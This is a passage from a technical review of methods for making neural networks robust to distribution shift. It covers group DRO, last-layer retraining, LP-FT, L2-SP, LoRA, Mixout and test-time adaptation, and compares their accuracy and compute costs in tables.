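2. Multiply q_g by the exponential of the loss times a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the loss multiplied by q_g.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. But a large network can fit every training example, including those in the smallest group. Once all the losses are near zero, reweighting them has little effect. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

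| Regularisation | Waterbirds: ERM | Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | no benefit | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO needed strong regularisation to help at all. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there even with standard settings. Regularisation stops the network from fitting all the training data, and group DRO then stops it from fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's.

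Small groups overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This makes training concentrate on the smaller groups. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler option is to sample every group equally often. In a separate comparison by Sagawa and colleagues with more tuning, this gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it did worse than ERM. However, *Simple data balancing achieces competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that balancing classes or groups matched the best specialised methods, trained faster and added no hyperparameters.

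### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of backgrounds matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When all the training backgrounds matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned the useful features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

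Their method, deep feature reweighting, corrects only that layer:

1. Train a network with ordinary ERM.
2. Take a held-out set with equally many examples from each group, and compute the network's features for them.
3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, and leave all the other weights unchanged.

For a ResNet-50 with two classes, the new layer has about 4,100 weights, compared with about 25 million in the whole network. Each held-out image needs only one forward pass, since its features never change. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining only this layer matched or beat the best methods on standard benchmarks. For large ImageNet models, retraining took minutes on one graphics processor and also reduced the models' reliance on background and texture.

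Some researchers found that retraining the last layer helped even without group labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of groups in both the training set and the held-out set while keeping the amount of data fixed. They found that retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

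Methods without group labels achieve some of this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Examples that the network gets wrong often belong to rare groups, so this weighting tends to give those groups more influence. Hill and colleagues expect training on a set balanced with real group labels to remain the upper limit for such methods.

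Retraining the last layer also fails if the useful features never reach it. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in an artificial dataset that paired a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck, when the digit predicted the label perfectly. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky therefore select features from all layers in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

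### The cost of group labels and tuning

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, of which there are 4,795 in Waterbirds, 162,770 in CelebA and 206,175 in MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer needs group labels only for the held-out set, but if 5% of waterbirds appear on land, finding 50 such pictures still means checking about 1,000 waterbirds. Both methods also require knowing in advance which spurious feature to label.

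Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. On all of Sagawa and colleagues' image datasets, choosing by average validation accuracy would have favoured standard ERM over regularised group DRO, even though ERM was much less accurate on the rare groups. Tuning group DRO means searching over weight decay, training length and C together, with a full training run for each combination of weight decay and C. Tuning takes much less compute when retraining the last layer, because each new setting only requires another logistic regression on features the network has already computed.

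## Fine-tuning that keeps a network close to its pretrained weights

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can raise its ID accuracy but lower its OOD accuracy, as Wortsman and colleagues found with CLIP. WiSE-FT and MonoSoup recover some of the lost OOD accuracy after training. Other methods try to prevent the loss by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the network. One of them, High-rate Mixout, reportedly needs only one training run to match an ensemble of 18 networks.

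### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced the drop in OOD accuracy to the output layer, which usually starts from random weights. They analysed a simple network f(x) = v·Bx, in which the matrix B computes the features and the vector v is the output layer. Linear probing trains only v and keeps the pretrained B, while full fine-tuning trains both. Their argument against full fine-tuning has four steps:

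1. The gradient for B is built from the training inputs, so B changes only in the directions that those inputs span. In any direction u at right angles to all of them, the features Bu stay as they were.
2. The output layer starts out wrong, so v has to change a lot. B changes along with it, because changing the features also reduces the loss.
3. Training ends when v fits the changed features of the training inputs.
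4. An OOD input may point partly in new directions. There the network applies the same v to unchanged features, and the two no longer match.

Suppose a network outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ is its single feature, with pretrained values b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). The pretrained feature is then perfect, and the best output weight is v = 2. In all the training inputs, x₂ = 0. Linear probing, which trains only v, finds v = 2 and gives the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 stops once vb₁ = 2. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² at its initial value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, with b₂ still at 1. The network is right on every training input, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping earlier makes this error larger, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

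Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing has no OOD error, while full fine-tuning from a random output layer has OOD error throughout training. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower ID error because it can correct them.

### Training the output layer first

Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the output layer alone and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, the second stage would start at v = 2 with zero loss, so no weights would change. The table compares the three methods on real images, mostly with ResNet-50s.

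| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six ID sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average of ten OOD sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| STL photographs, after training on CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1, after training on CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Photographs, paintings and clip art, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
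| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after training on North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

LP-FT takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, because its first stage requires little. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave the two methods the same computation, with five epochs for each stage of LP-FT and ten for full fine-tuning. LP-FT also improves effective robustness, so its OOD gain does not come only from higher ID accuracy. When both networks scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10 during training, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

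The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, as the theory predicts. But the theory also requires ID features to move more than OOD features, and under full fine-tuning they moved only about 13% more.

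The argument applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animals and linear probing scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles CIFAR-10.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT only delays the distortion. In its experiments, the second stage of LP-FT distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. The paper favours a lower learning rate for the inner layers throughout training. Kumar and colleagues had tried something similar on Living-17. Using a tenfold higher learning rate for the output layer raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, compared with 82.6% for LP-FT.

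### Penalising the distance from the pretrained weights

The most direct way to keep a network close to its starting point is to penalise the distance. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which may be far from their pretrained values. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced it with

(α/2)‖w − w₀‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²,

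where w₀ holds the pretrained weights, w their current values and v the weights of the new output layer. They call this L2-SP, for "starting point".

To see what the penalty does, treat the loss as quadratic around its minimum w*. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the penalised solution lies at

[λ/(λ + α)]·w* + [α/(λ + α)]·w₀.

The weights go 90% of the way to the new minimum if λ is nine times α, but only 10% if λ is a ninth of α. L2-SP thus resembles WiSE-FT with a separate interpolation constant for each direction, and the weights move mainly in the directions that the new task depends on.

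L2-SP adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step for a ResNet-101, but it requires storing a copy of the pretrained weights. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, it raised ID accuracy from 81.4% with ordinary weight decay to 85.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the network's original task, fell by 14.1 points after fine-tuning with ordinary weight decay and by 4.7 points with L2-SP. Li and colleagues did not test shifted inputs, and less forgetting does not necessarily mean better accuracy on them.

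The available OOD results are modest. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that such a penalty raised OOD accuracy by 2.3 points, less than half the gain from LP-FT, even though they tried 30 settings for the penalty and only six for LP-FT. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found almost no benefit from either method on OfficeHome. Their ResNet-50 scored 70.5% with ERM, 70.6% with L2-SP and 70.7% with LP-FT, and a small vision transformer gained nothing from LP-FT.

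That null result is weak evidence against L2-SP, because the published search space does not list the penalty's strength, which may have been too low. LP-FT depends on the pretrained features, and Kumar and colleagues did not expect features pretrained only on ImageNet to be good enough for the drawings in DomainNet; OfficeHome also contains clip art. Across DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues did find that ERM improved slightly when it started with a trained output layer.

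### Low-rank updates

LoRA restricts the change to each weight matrix to a low rank. It does not limit the size of the change, so LoRA alone does not guarantee that a network stays close to its pretrained weights. On OfficeHome, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured 71.5% accuracy for a vision transformer with LoRA of rank 64, compared with 71.1% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's reported training computation is 0.48× that of ordinary training, but this figure seems to leave out the forward pass. The paper's formulas give 5.6 billion operations for the forward pass and 6.7 billion for the backward pass. The total is 12.3 billion, or 0.89× the 13.8 billion for ordinary training.

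How much a low rank reduces accuracy depends on the task. Deleting the smaller components of a finished update lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that a few components were enough on 20 mostly small image tasks. Training at a low rank from the start might find a better solution than deleting components from a finished update.

LoRA has no consistent OOD advantage in language models either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning for classifiers that flag unsafe prompts. The table gives scores on two OOD sets, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

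| Classifier | WildJailbreak, LoRA | Full | ToxicChat, LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with a classification layer | 54.5 (1.5) | 56.5 (2.3) | 75.4 (2.0) | 77.1 (4.2) |
| Decoder that writes a verdict | 55.7 (2.2) | 57.7 (2.4) | 76.8 (3.3) | 77.8 (5.3) |
| Decoder that writes a verdict and a reason | 69.0 (3.4) | 68.7 (3.7) | 84.5 (6.2) | 86.3 (3.2) |
| Encoder with a classification layer | 63.8 (2.9) | 69.6 (3.0) | 79.1 (4.1) | 82.4 (3.8) |

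Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the spread across seeds. Adding a reason to the verdict had a much larger effect than the choice of fine-tuning method.

### Mixout

Mixout adapts dropout to pretrained networks. Dropout has the same effect as setting random weights to zero, whereas Mixout sets them back to their pretrained values. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, introduced it for language models. Let p be the probability of swapping a weight back, θ₀ its pretrained value and Δ the change learned so far. (The High-rate Mixout paper uses p this way in its text, but for the probability of keeping a weight in its equations.) Each training step works as follows:

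1. Choose at random which weights to swap, each with probability p.
2. Use θ₀ for the swapped weights and θ₀ + Δ/(1 − p) for the others.
3. Compute the loss, and update Δ only for the weights that were not swapped.

In each training step, dividing the changes that remain by 1 − p keeps the average change equal to Δ. With p = 0.9, those changes are multiplied by ten. At inference, every weight is θ₀ + Δ, so the network needs one ordinary forward pass.

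For a quadratic loss with curvature m, the expected training loss is the ordinary loss plus

(m/2) · [p/(1 − p)] · ‖Δ‖².

This is the L2-SP penalty, with a strength that depends on the curvature. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at p = 0.1, 4 at p = 0.8 and 9 at p = 0.9, so high swap rates keep the network much closer to its pretrained weights.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 20 times on each of several small datasets. On a dataset with 2,500 examples, average accuracy was 56.5% with dropout and weight decay and 64.3% with mixout at p = 0.9. The best run's accuracy barely changed (73.6% and 73.3%), so mixout mainly prevented failed runs. It made almost no difference with 67,000 training examples. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

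### High-rate Mixout compared with an ensemble of 18

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested Mixout under distribution shift in October 2025 and found that it needed high swap rates, 0.9 for a vision transformer and 0.8 for a ResNet-50. In the ResNet-50 they swapped whole convolution kernels, which scored 1.6 points higher on OfficeHome than swapping individual weights.

The table shows OOD accuracy on DomainBed. VLCS contains ordinary photographs from four collections. The ensemble and DiWA, which averages weights, use the same 18 networks.

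| Method | Training | Inference | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | Without TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 1× | 1× | 87.7% | 79.6% | 70.5% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Ensemble | 18× | 18× | 89.1% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| DiWA | 18× | 1× | 89.2% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
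| High-rate Mixout | 0.73× | 1× | 87.9% | 79.4% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% | 69.1% | 71.8% |
| **ViT-S/16** | | | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 1× | 1× | 86.0% | 79.8% | 71.1% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble | 18× | 18× | 87.9% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| DiWA | 18× | 1× | 88.4% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 67.1% | 72.6% |
| High-rate Mixout | 0.69× | 1× | 86.8% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 66.3% | 71.5% |

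With the ResNet-50, Mixout matches the ensemble's average only because of TerraIncognita, the wildlife photographs. On the other four datasets, the ensemble leads by an average of 0.7 points, and Mixout is only 0.2 points better than ERM. Most of Mixout's advantage on TerraIncognita comes from one of its four camera sites, where Mixout scored 56.9% and the ensemble 46.4%. That site alone adds 0.5 points to Mixout's overall average relative to the ensemble's, which is more than Mixout's overall lead of 0.3 points.

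With the vision transformer, the ensemble has the higher average even when TerraIncognita is included. Across both networks, it scores higher in seven of the ten comparisons. The paper's appendix lists a higher TerraIncognita score for Mixout with the transformer, 47.2%, which would raise Mixout's average to about 66.7%, still below the ensemble's.

The lead of 0.3 points is also small compared with the variation between seeds. Mixout's standard error over three seeds was 0.3 to 0.9 points per dataset, which puts the standard error of its average across datasets at about 0.25 points if the errors are independent. The paper reports no spread for the ensemble. The evidence that Mixout beats ERM on wildlife photographs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matches ensembles. All of these results come from one paper, and nobody seems to have replicated them independently. Aminbeidokhti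 and colleagues also report only accuracy, so Mixout's effect on calibration and detection remains untested.

### What High-rate Mixout costs

The 0.73× figure counts operations, not measured time. Computing the gradients of the weights takes F of the 3F operations in an ordinary training step. With p = 0.8, Mixout needs only a fifth of these gradients, so the total falls to 2.2F. However, processors cannot easily skip individual weights scattered through a matrix, and Mixout must also assemble a new mixture of weights at every step. Lee and colleagues measured 843 seconds for fine-tuning BERT with Mixout and 636 seconds with dropout.

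Mixout's memory saving is also uncertain. For a network with 25 million weights, a swap rate of 0.8 could reduce the stored gradients from 100 to 20 megabytes. But Mixout also needs 100 megabytes for the pretrained weights, and Adam's running averages still take 200 megabytes because they cover every weight. The total would be about 420 megabytes, compared with 400 for ordinary training.

The 18 models behind the ensemble's 18× figure came from the hyperparameter search that selected the ERM baseline, so anyone who runs that search already has them. Mixout needed its own search. With the swap rate fixed in advance, 18 runs at 0.73× take as much computation as 13 ordinary runs, but a full grid over nine swap rates would contain 162 settings. Mixout's most certain advantage over the ensemble is therefore at inference, where it needs one forward pass instead of 18. DiWA also needs only one,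 and its average was 0.2 points lower than Mixout's with the ResNet-50 and 0.7 points higher with the transformer.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute Mixout's accuracy to the randomly mixed networks acting as an implicit ensemble. Redrawing the mixture matters, since keeping the same weights swapped throughout training did worse than ERM. But on unfamiliar art images, averaging the predictions of 100 mixed networks was about one point less accurate than running the network once with all its learned changes. Mixout may therefore work as much by keeping the network close to its pretrained weights as by imitating an ensemble.

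### When the pretrained features are poor

Staying close to a pretrained network helps only if that network is a good starting point. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training examples took all their cities from one of two regions, and the OOD test mixed the regions.

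The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (the correlation between weight change and generalisation was −0.40). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the internal representations, models with poor representations could no longer learn the task well even in distribution. ID accuracy then ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with a median of 89% under ordinary fine-tuning.

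Copying better representations from another model improved OOD accuracy where ordinary fine-tuning did not. Yang and Park trained two weak models to match the internal representations of a strong one, which raised their OOD accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the strong model's outputs instead left their accuracy near the minimum. Matching representations also raised the OOD accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from 25.6% to 40.3%. It requires a second pretrained model with better representations, and pretraining loss poorly predicted which models had them.

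## Adapting a network to its test inputs

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use by learning from the unlabelled inputs it receives. It needs little or no extra training, but like an ensemble, it can increase the computation for every prediction.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which turn each channel's activation z into

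γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. After training, the layer normally keeps using μ and σ from the training data. Suppose these are 2 and 1, but fog lowers the channel's actual mean and standard deviation to 1 and 0.5. An activation of 1.5 is high for a foggy picture, but normalizing it with the stored statistics gives −0.5. Normalizing it with statistics from foggy pictures gives +1, which is what the next layers would receive on a clear day.

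Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimate the statistics from n test images and mix them with the training statistics:

μ = [N/(N + n)] · μ_train + [n/(N + n)] · μ_test,

and likewise for the variance. The constant N is the number of images that the training statistics count for. The method needs no labels or gradients, and each image takes one forward pass.

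A ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when the method used all the images of a corruption. It fell to 65.0 with batches of eight images, and to 71.4 with a single image and N = 16. The method also lowered the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0, so it adds to the benefit of regularisation.

The benefit of recomputing batch-normalization statistics is much less reliable outside artificial corruptions. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that it improved both single networks and ensembles of ten on corrupted images. But on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, it lowered a single network's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% and the ensemble's from 65.5% to 62.1%. Broad pretraining also removes most of the gain. Schneider and colleagues measured an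 mCE of 51.7 before adaptation and 51.6 after for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and adaptation made a larger version worse.

### Entropy minimisation

Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights. It lowers the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p_c log p_c, because confident predictions tend to be right more often, even on corrupted images. Each batch goes through four steps:

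1. Run the batch through the network, with normalisation statistics from that batch, and output the predictions.
2. Average the entropy of the predictions.
3. Take one gradient step on γ and β, and leave all other weights alone.
4. Use the new values for the next batch.

Tent needs batches because a network can always minimise the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Sharing γ and β across many images makes this harder, though not impossible.

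On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so recomputing the statistics accounted for almost nine tenths of the improvement. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 44.0% with Tent, compared with 51.7% for a network trained with AugMix and not adapted. But when a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the network's initial predictions were wrong, and making them more confident probably reinforced the mistakes.

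### Augmented copies of one input

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts a network to one test image at a time. For each ImageNet image, it makes 64 altered copies with AugMix's operations, averages the network's predicted probabilities across the copies, and takes one gradient step on all the weights to reduce the entropy of that average. The updated network then labels the original image, and MEMO restores the old weights.

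Averaging the predictions before computing the entropy, rather than computing each prediction's entropy and averaging the results, rewards agreement between copies. If one copy gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and another gets 0.01 and 0.99, each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

A simpler method, test-time augmentation, outputs p̄ without changing the weights. The table compares these methods on a ResNet-50. MEMO's scores are with single-image statistics, which it uses by default.

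| Method | Images needed | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9% | 100.0% |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3% | 98.4% |
| Statistics from one image | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1% | 99.4% |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| Statistics from a batch | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7% | 99.8% |
| Tent | batches of 64 | 54.4 | 57.7% | 99.8% |

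On ImageNet-C, most of MEMO's gain comes from the single-image statistics, which take almost no computation. The copies and the gradient step lower mCE by only another 1.5 points. They help more with a small vision transformer designed for robustness, where MEMO lowers mCE from 49.4 to 40.6 and single-image statistics alone lower it only to 48.0. MEMO also beats Tent on all three test sets with that network.

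### Test-time training with an auxiliary task

Test-time training requires a change to the original training. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) train a network with shared lower layers and two branches. One branch classifies the image, and the other predicts whether it has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels, so the network can keep training on it with test images. For each image, the standard version updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classifies the image and discards the updates. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the updates.

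A small step on the rotation loss ℓ_r changes the classification loss ℓ_c by approximately

−η ∇ℓ_c · ∇ℓ_r,

where η is the step size. Adaptation therefore helps when the two gradients point in similar directions. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes, and Sun and colleagues suggest that rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes.

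Zhang and colleagues reported average errors on CIFAR-10-C of 22.5% for the ordinary network, 21.5% for test-time training, 19.9% for test-time augmentation and 19.6% for MEMO. Test-time augmentation, which only averages predictions over augmented copies of the input, did almost as well as MEMO without computing any gradients.

Later versions replace rotation prediction with richer tasks. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) describes hiding around 80% of an image's patches and training the network to reconstruct them. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) trains the network to predict the next frame of a video.

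### The cost of one prediction

In units of F, the computation in one forward pass, an ordinary prediction takes F and an ensemble of five takes 5F. Tent adds a backward pass of up to 2F, but it can skip nearly all the weight gradients, which are half of that, because it updates so few weights. It therefore takes between 2F and 3F, depending on the software. MEMO needs a forward and a full backward pass for each copy, plus a final forward pass:

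64 × 3F + F = 193F.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | F | none |
| Recomputed statistics | about F | none |
| Tent | 2F to 3F | none |
| Ensemble of five | 5F | four more networks |
| MEMO, 4 copies | 13F | none |
| Test-time augmentation, 64 copies | 64F | none |
| MEMO, 64 copies | 193F | none |
| Test-time training, ten steps on 32 copies | about 961F | auxiliary branch |

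Tent takes less computation than the ensemble at every stage. MEMO trains four fewer networks than the ensemble, which saves about 1.4 billion F if each network is trained for ninety passes over ImageNet. But MEMO uses 188F more per query, so its total computation exceeds the ensemble's after about 7 million queries.

Measured times differ from these counts. Zhang and colleagues report that MEMO takes 0.97 seconds per image, 39 times as long as the 0.025 seconds for single-image statistics. Most of MEMO's time went into making the copies one after another. With four copies, it took 0.10 seconds and still improved accuracy substantially. Sun and colleagues found that skipping adaptation for the roughly 80% of images with a low rotation loss had little effect on accuracy.

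### When the data stream does not wait

Most evaluations let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a stream that delivers batches of 64 images as fast as the unadapted network can label them. A method that takes k times as long as the unadapted network, rounded up to a whole number, adapts only to every k-th batch. The most recently adapted network labels the batches in between.

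They tested 15 methods with a ResNet-50, mainly on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Five of those in the table are new here:

- EATA applies Tent only to confident, non-redundant predictions and penalises forgetting.
- SHOT updates the whole feature extractor, and rewards confident predictions that are spread across the classes.
- SAR skips images with unreliable gradients and looks for flat regions of the entropy.
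- CoTTA trains the network on its own predictions for augmented copies.
- DDA uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean each picture.

The last column comes from a stricter test with only one network running, in which missed images get random labels.

| Method | Relative time | Error, stream waits | Error, stream runs on | Error, one network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
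| Recomputed statistics | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% | 85.3% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% | 92.6% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% | not given |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% | not given |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% | not given |

MEMO and DDA adapted to so few images that they lost almost all their benefit. SAR did worse than SHOT, an older method. Alfarra and colleagues write that recomputing statistics beat SAR by 1.7 points on the running stream, but SAR has the lower error in their results. With only one network, recomputing statistics was the only method in the table that beat no adaptation.

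The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. Even when new inputs were held until EATA had processed the earlier ones, it reduced the error there by only 8.1 points, from 63.8% to 55.7%, compared with 30 points on ImageNet-C.

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) object that the main protocol assumes a second network needs no extra compute, and that rounding up hides differences in speed. They measured times directly and found that recomputing statistics took 1.03 times as long as ordinary inference, Tent 2.43 times and SAR 4.89 times. Tent barely delayed the predictions for the current batch, because its backward pass comes after them, but that pass was still occupying the processor when the next batch arrived.

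With one network and a stream at full speed, Tent handled 41% of the batches at 40.3% accuracy, so it labelled 16.6% of all images correctly. The unadapted network labelled 18.2% correctly, and the network with recomputed statistics labelled 30.8% correctly. An ensemble of five that ran one member after another on the same processor would miss about four fifths of the batches. The penalty for slower methods depends on the time between batches, however. When that time was four times as long, the ranking of methods was almost the same as without time limits (a rank correlation of 0.97).

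Sreeram and colleagues also stopped adaptation after one second of extra computation (about 20 batches) and froze the network. Tent's accuracy then fell to 0.1%, chance level. They attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that keeps the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%.

### Small batches, uneven labels and long streams

Small batches give noisy statistics. Schneider and colleagues needed batches of about eight images to beat no adaptation when they didn't use the training statistics, and Nado and colleagues found little further gain beyond 100 images. When Alfarra and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to as little as one, nearly every batch-based method got much worse. Group normalisation avoids the problem by computing statistics within each image, but at a batch size of 64 it raised SAR's error from 56.2% to 65.8%.

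Changing label proportions also distort the statistics. If a batch contains only dogs, subtracting its mean removes part of what distinguishes dogs from other animals. RoTTA counters this by adapting on a memory of past images balanced by label. On CIFAR-10-C with uneven labels, it reduced the error from 43.5% to 26.5%. On a continuous stream, its error was 49.0%, worse than no adaptation, because the images it stored were too few and too similar.

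Mixed shifts are less damaging, at least for recomputed statistics. Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 kinds of corruption in batches of 500, and recomputed statistics still gave better calibration than the training statistics, though by a smaller margin. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) treats changing labels, single images and mixed shifts as the standard set of "wild" test conditions.

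Errors can accumulate over a long stream because the network learns from its own wrong predictions. Alfarra and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions one after another without resetting the network. Tent's average error was 84.6%, worse than with no adaptation, and SHOT's was 88.4%. EATA's was 56.4% with or without its penalty on forgetting, so its selection of images seems to matter more. When the stream didn't wait for the network to adapt, Tent's error fell to 65.6%, because it made fewer updates and so had fewer chances to go wrong. MEMO has the same weakness if it keeps its changes from one image to the next. In preliminary tests by Zhang and colleagues, it tended to eventually predict the same class for every image.

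One remedy, proposed in *RDumb* (2023), is to reset the network to its original weights at fixed intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that the best interval varies. There is little evidence on very long streams. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), most evaluations cover tens of shifts at most and rely on artificial corruptions.

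Results from other fields are also mixed. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested adaptation on recordings of brain activity and found that it often did worse than no adaptation. Methods that use gradients were the most likely to reduce performance.

### Vision-language models

In CLIP and similar models, methods can also adapt the text that describes each class. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes 64 views of an image, keeps those with confident predictions, and takes a gradient step on the prompt to reduce the entropy of their average prediction. The text network must then encode every class again (1,000 classes for ImageNet). *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting delay as prohibitive. Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and store features of earlier test images. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time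 Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes these methods as faster and generally more accurate.

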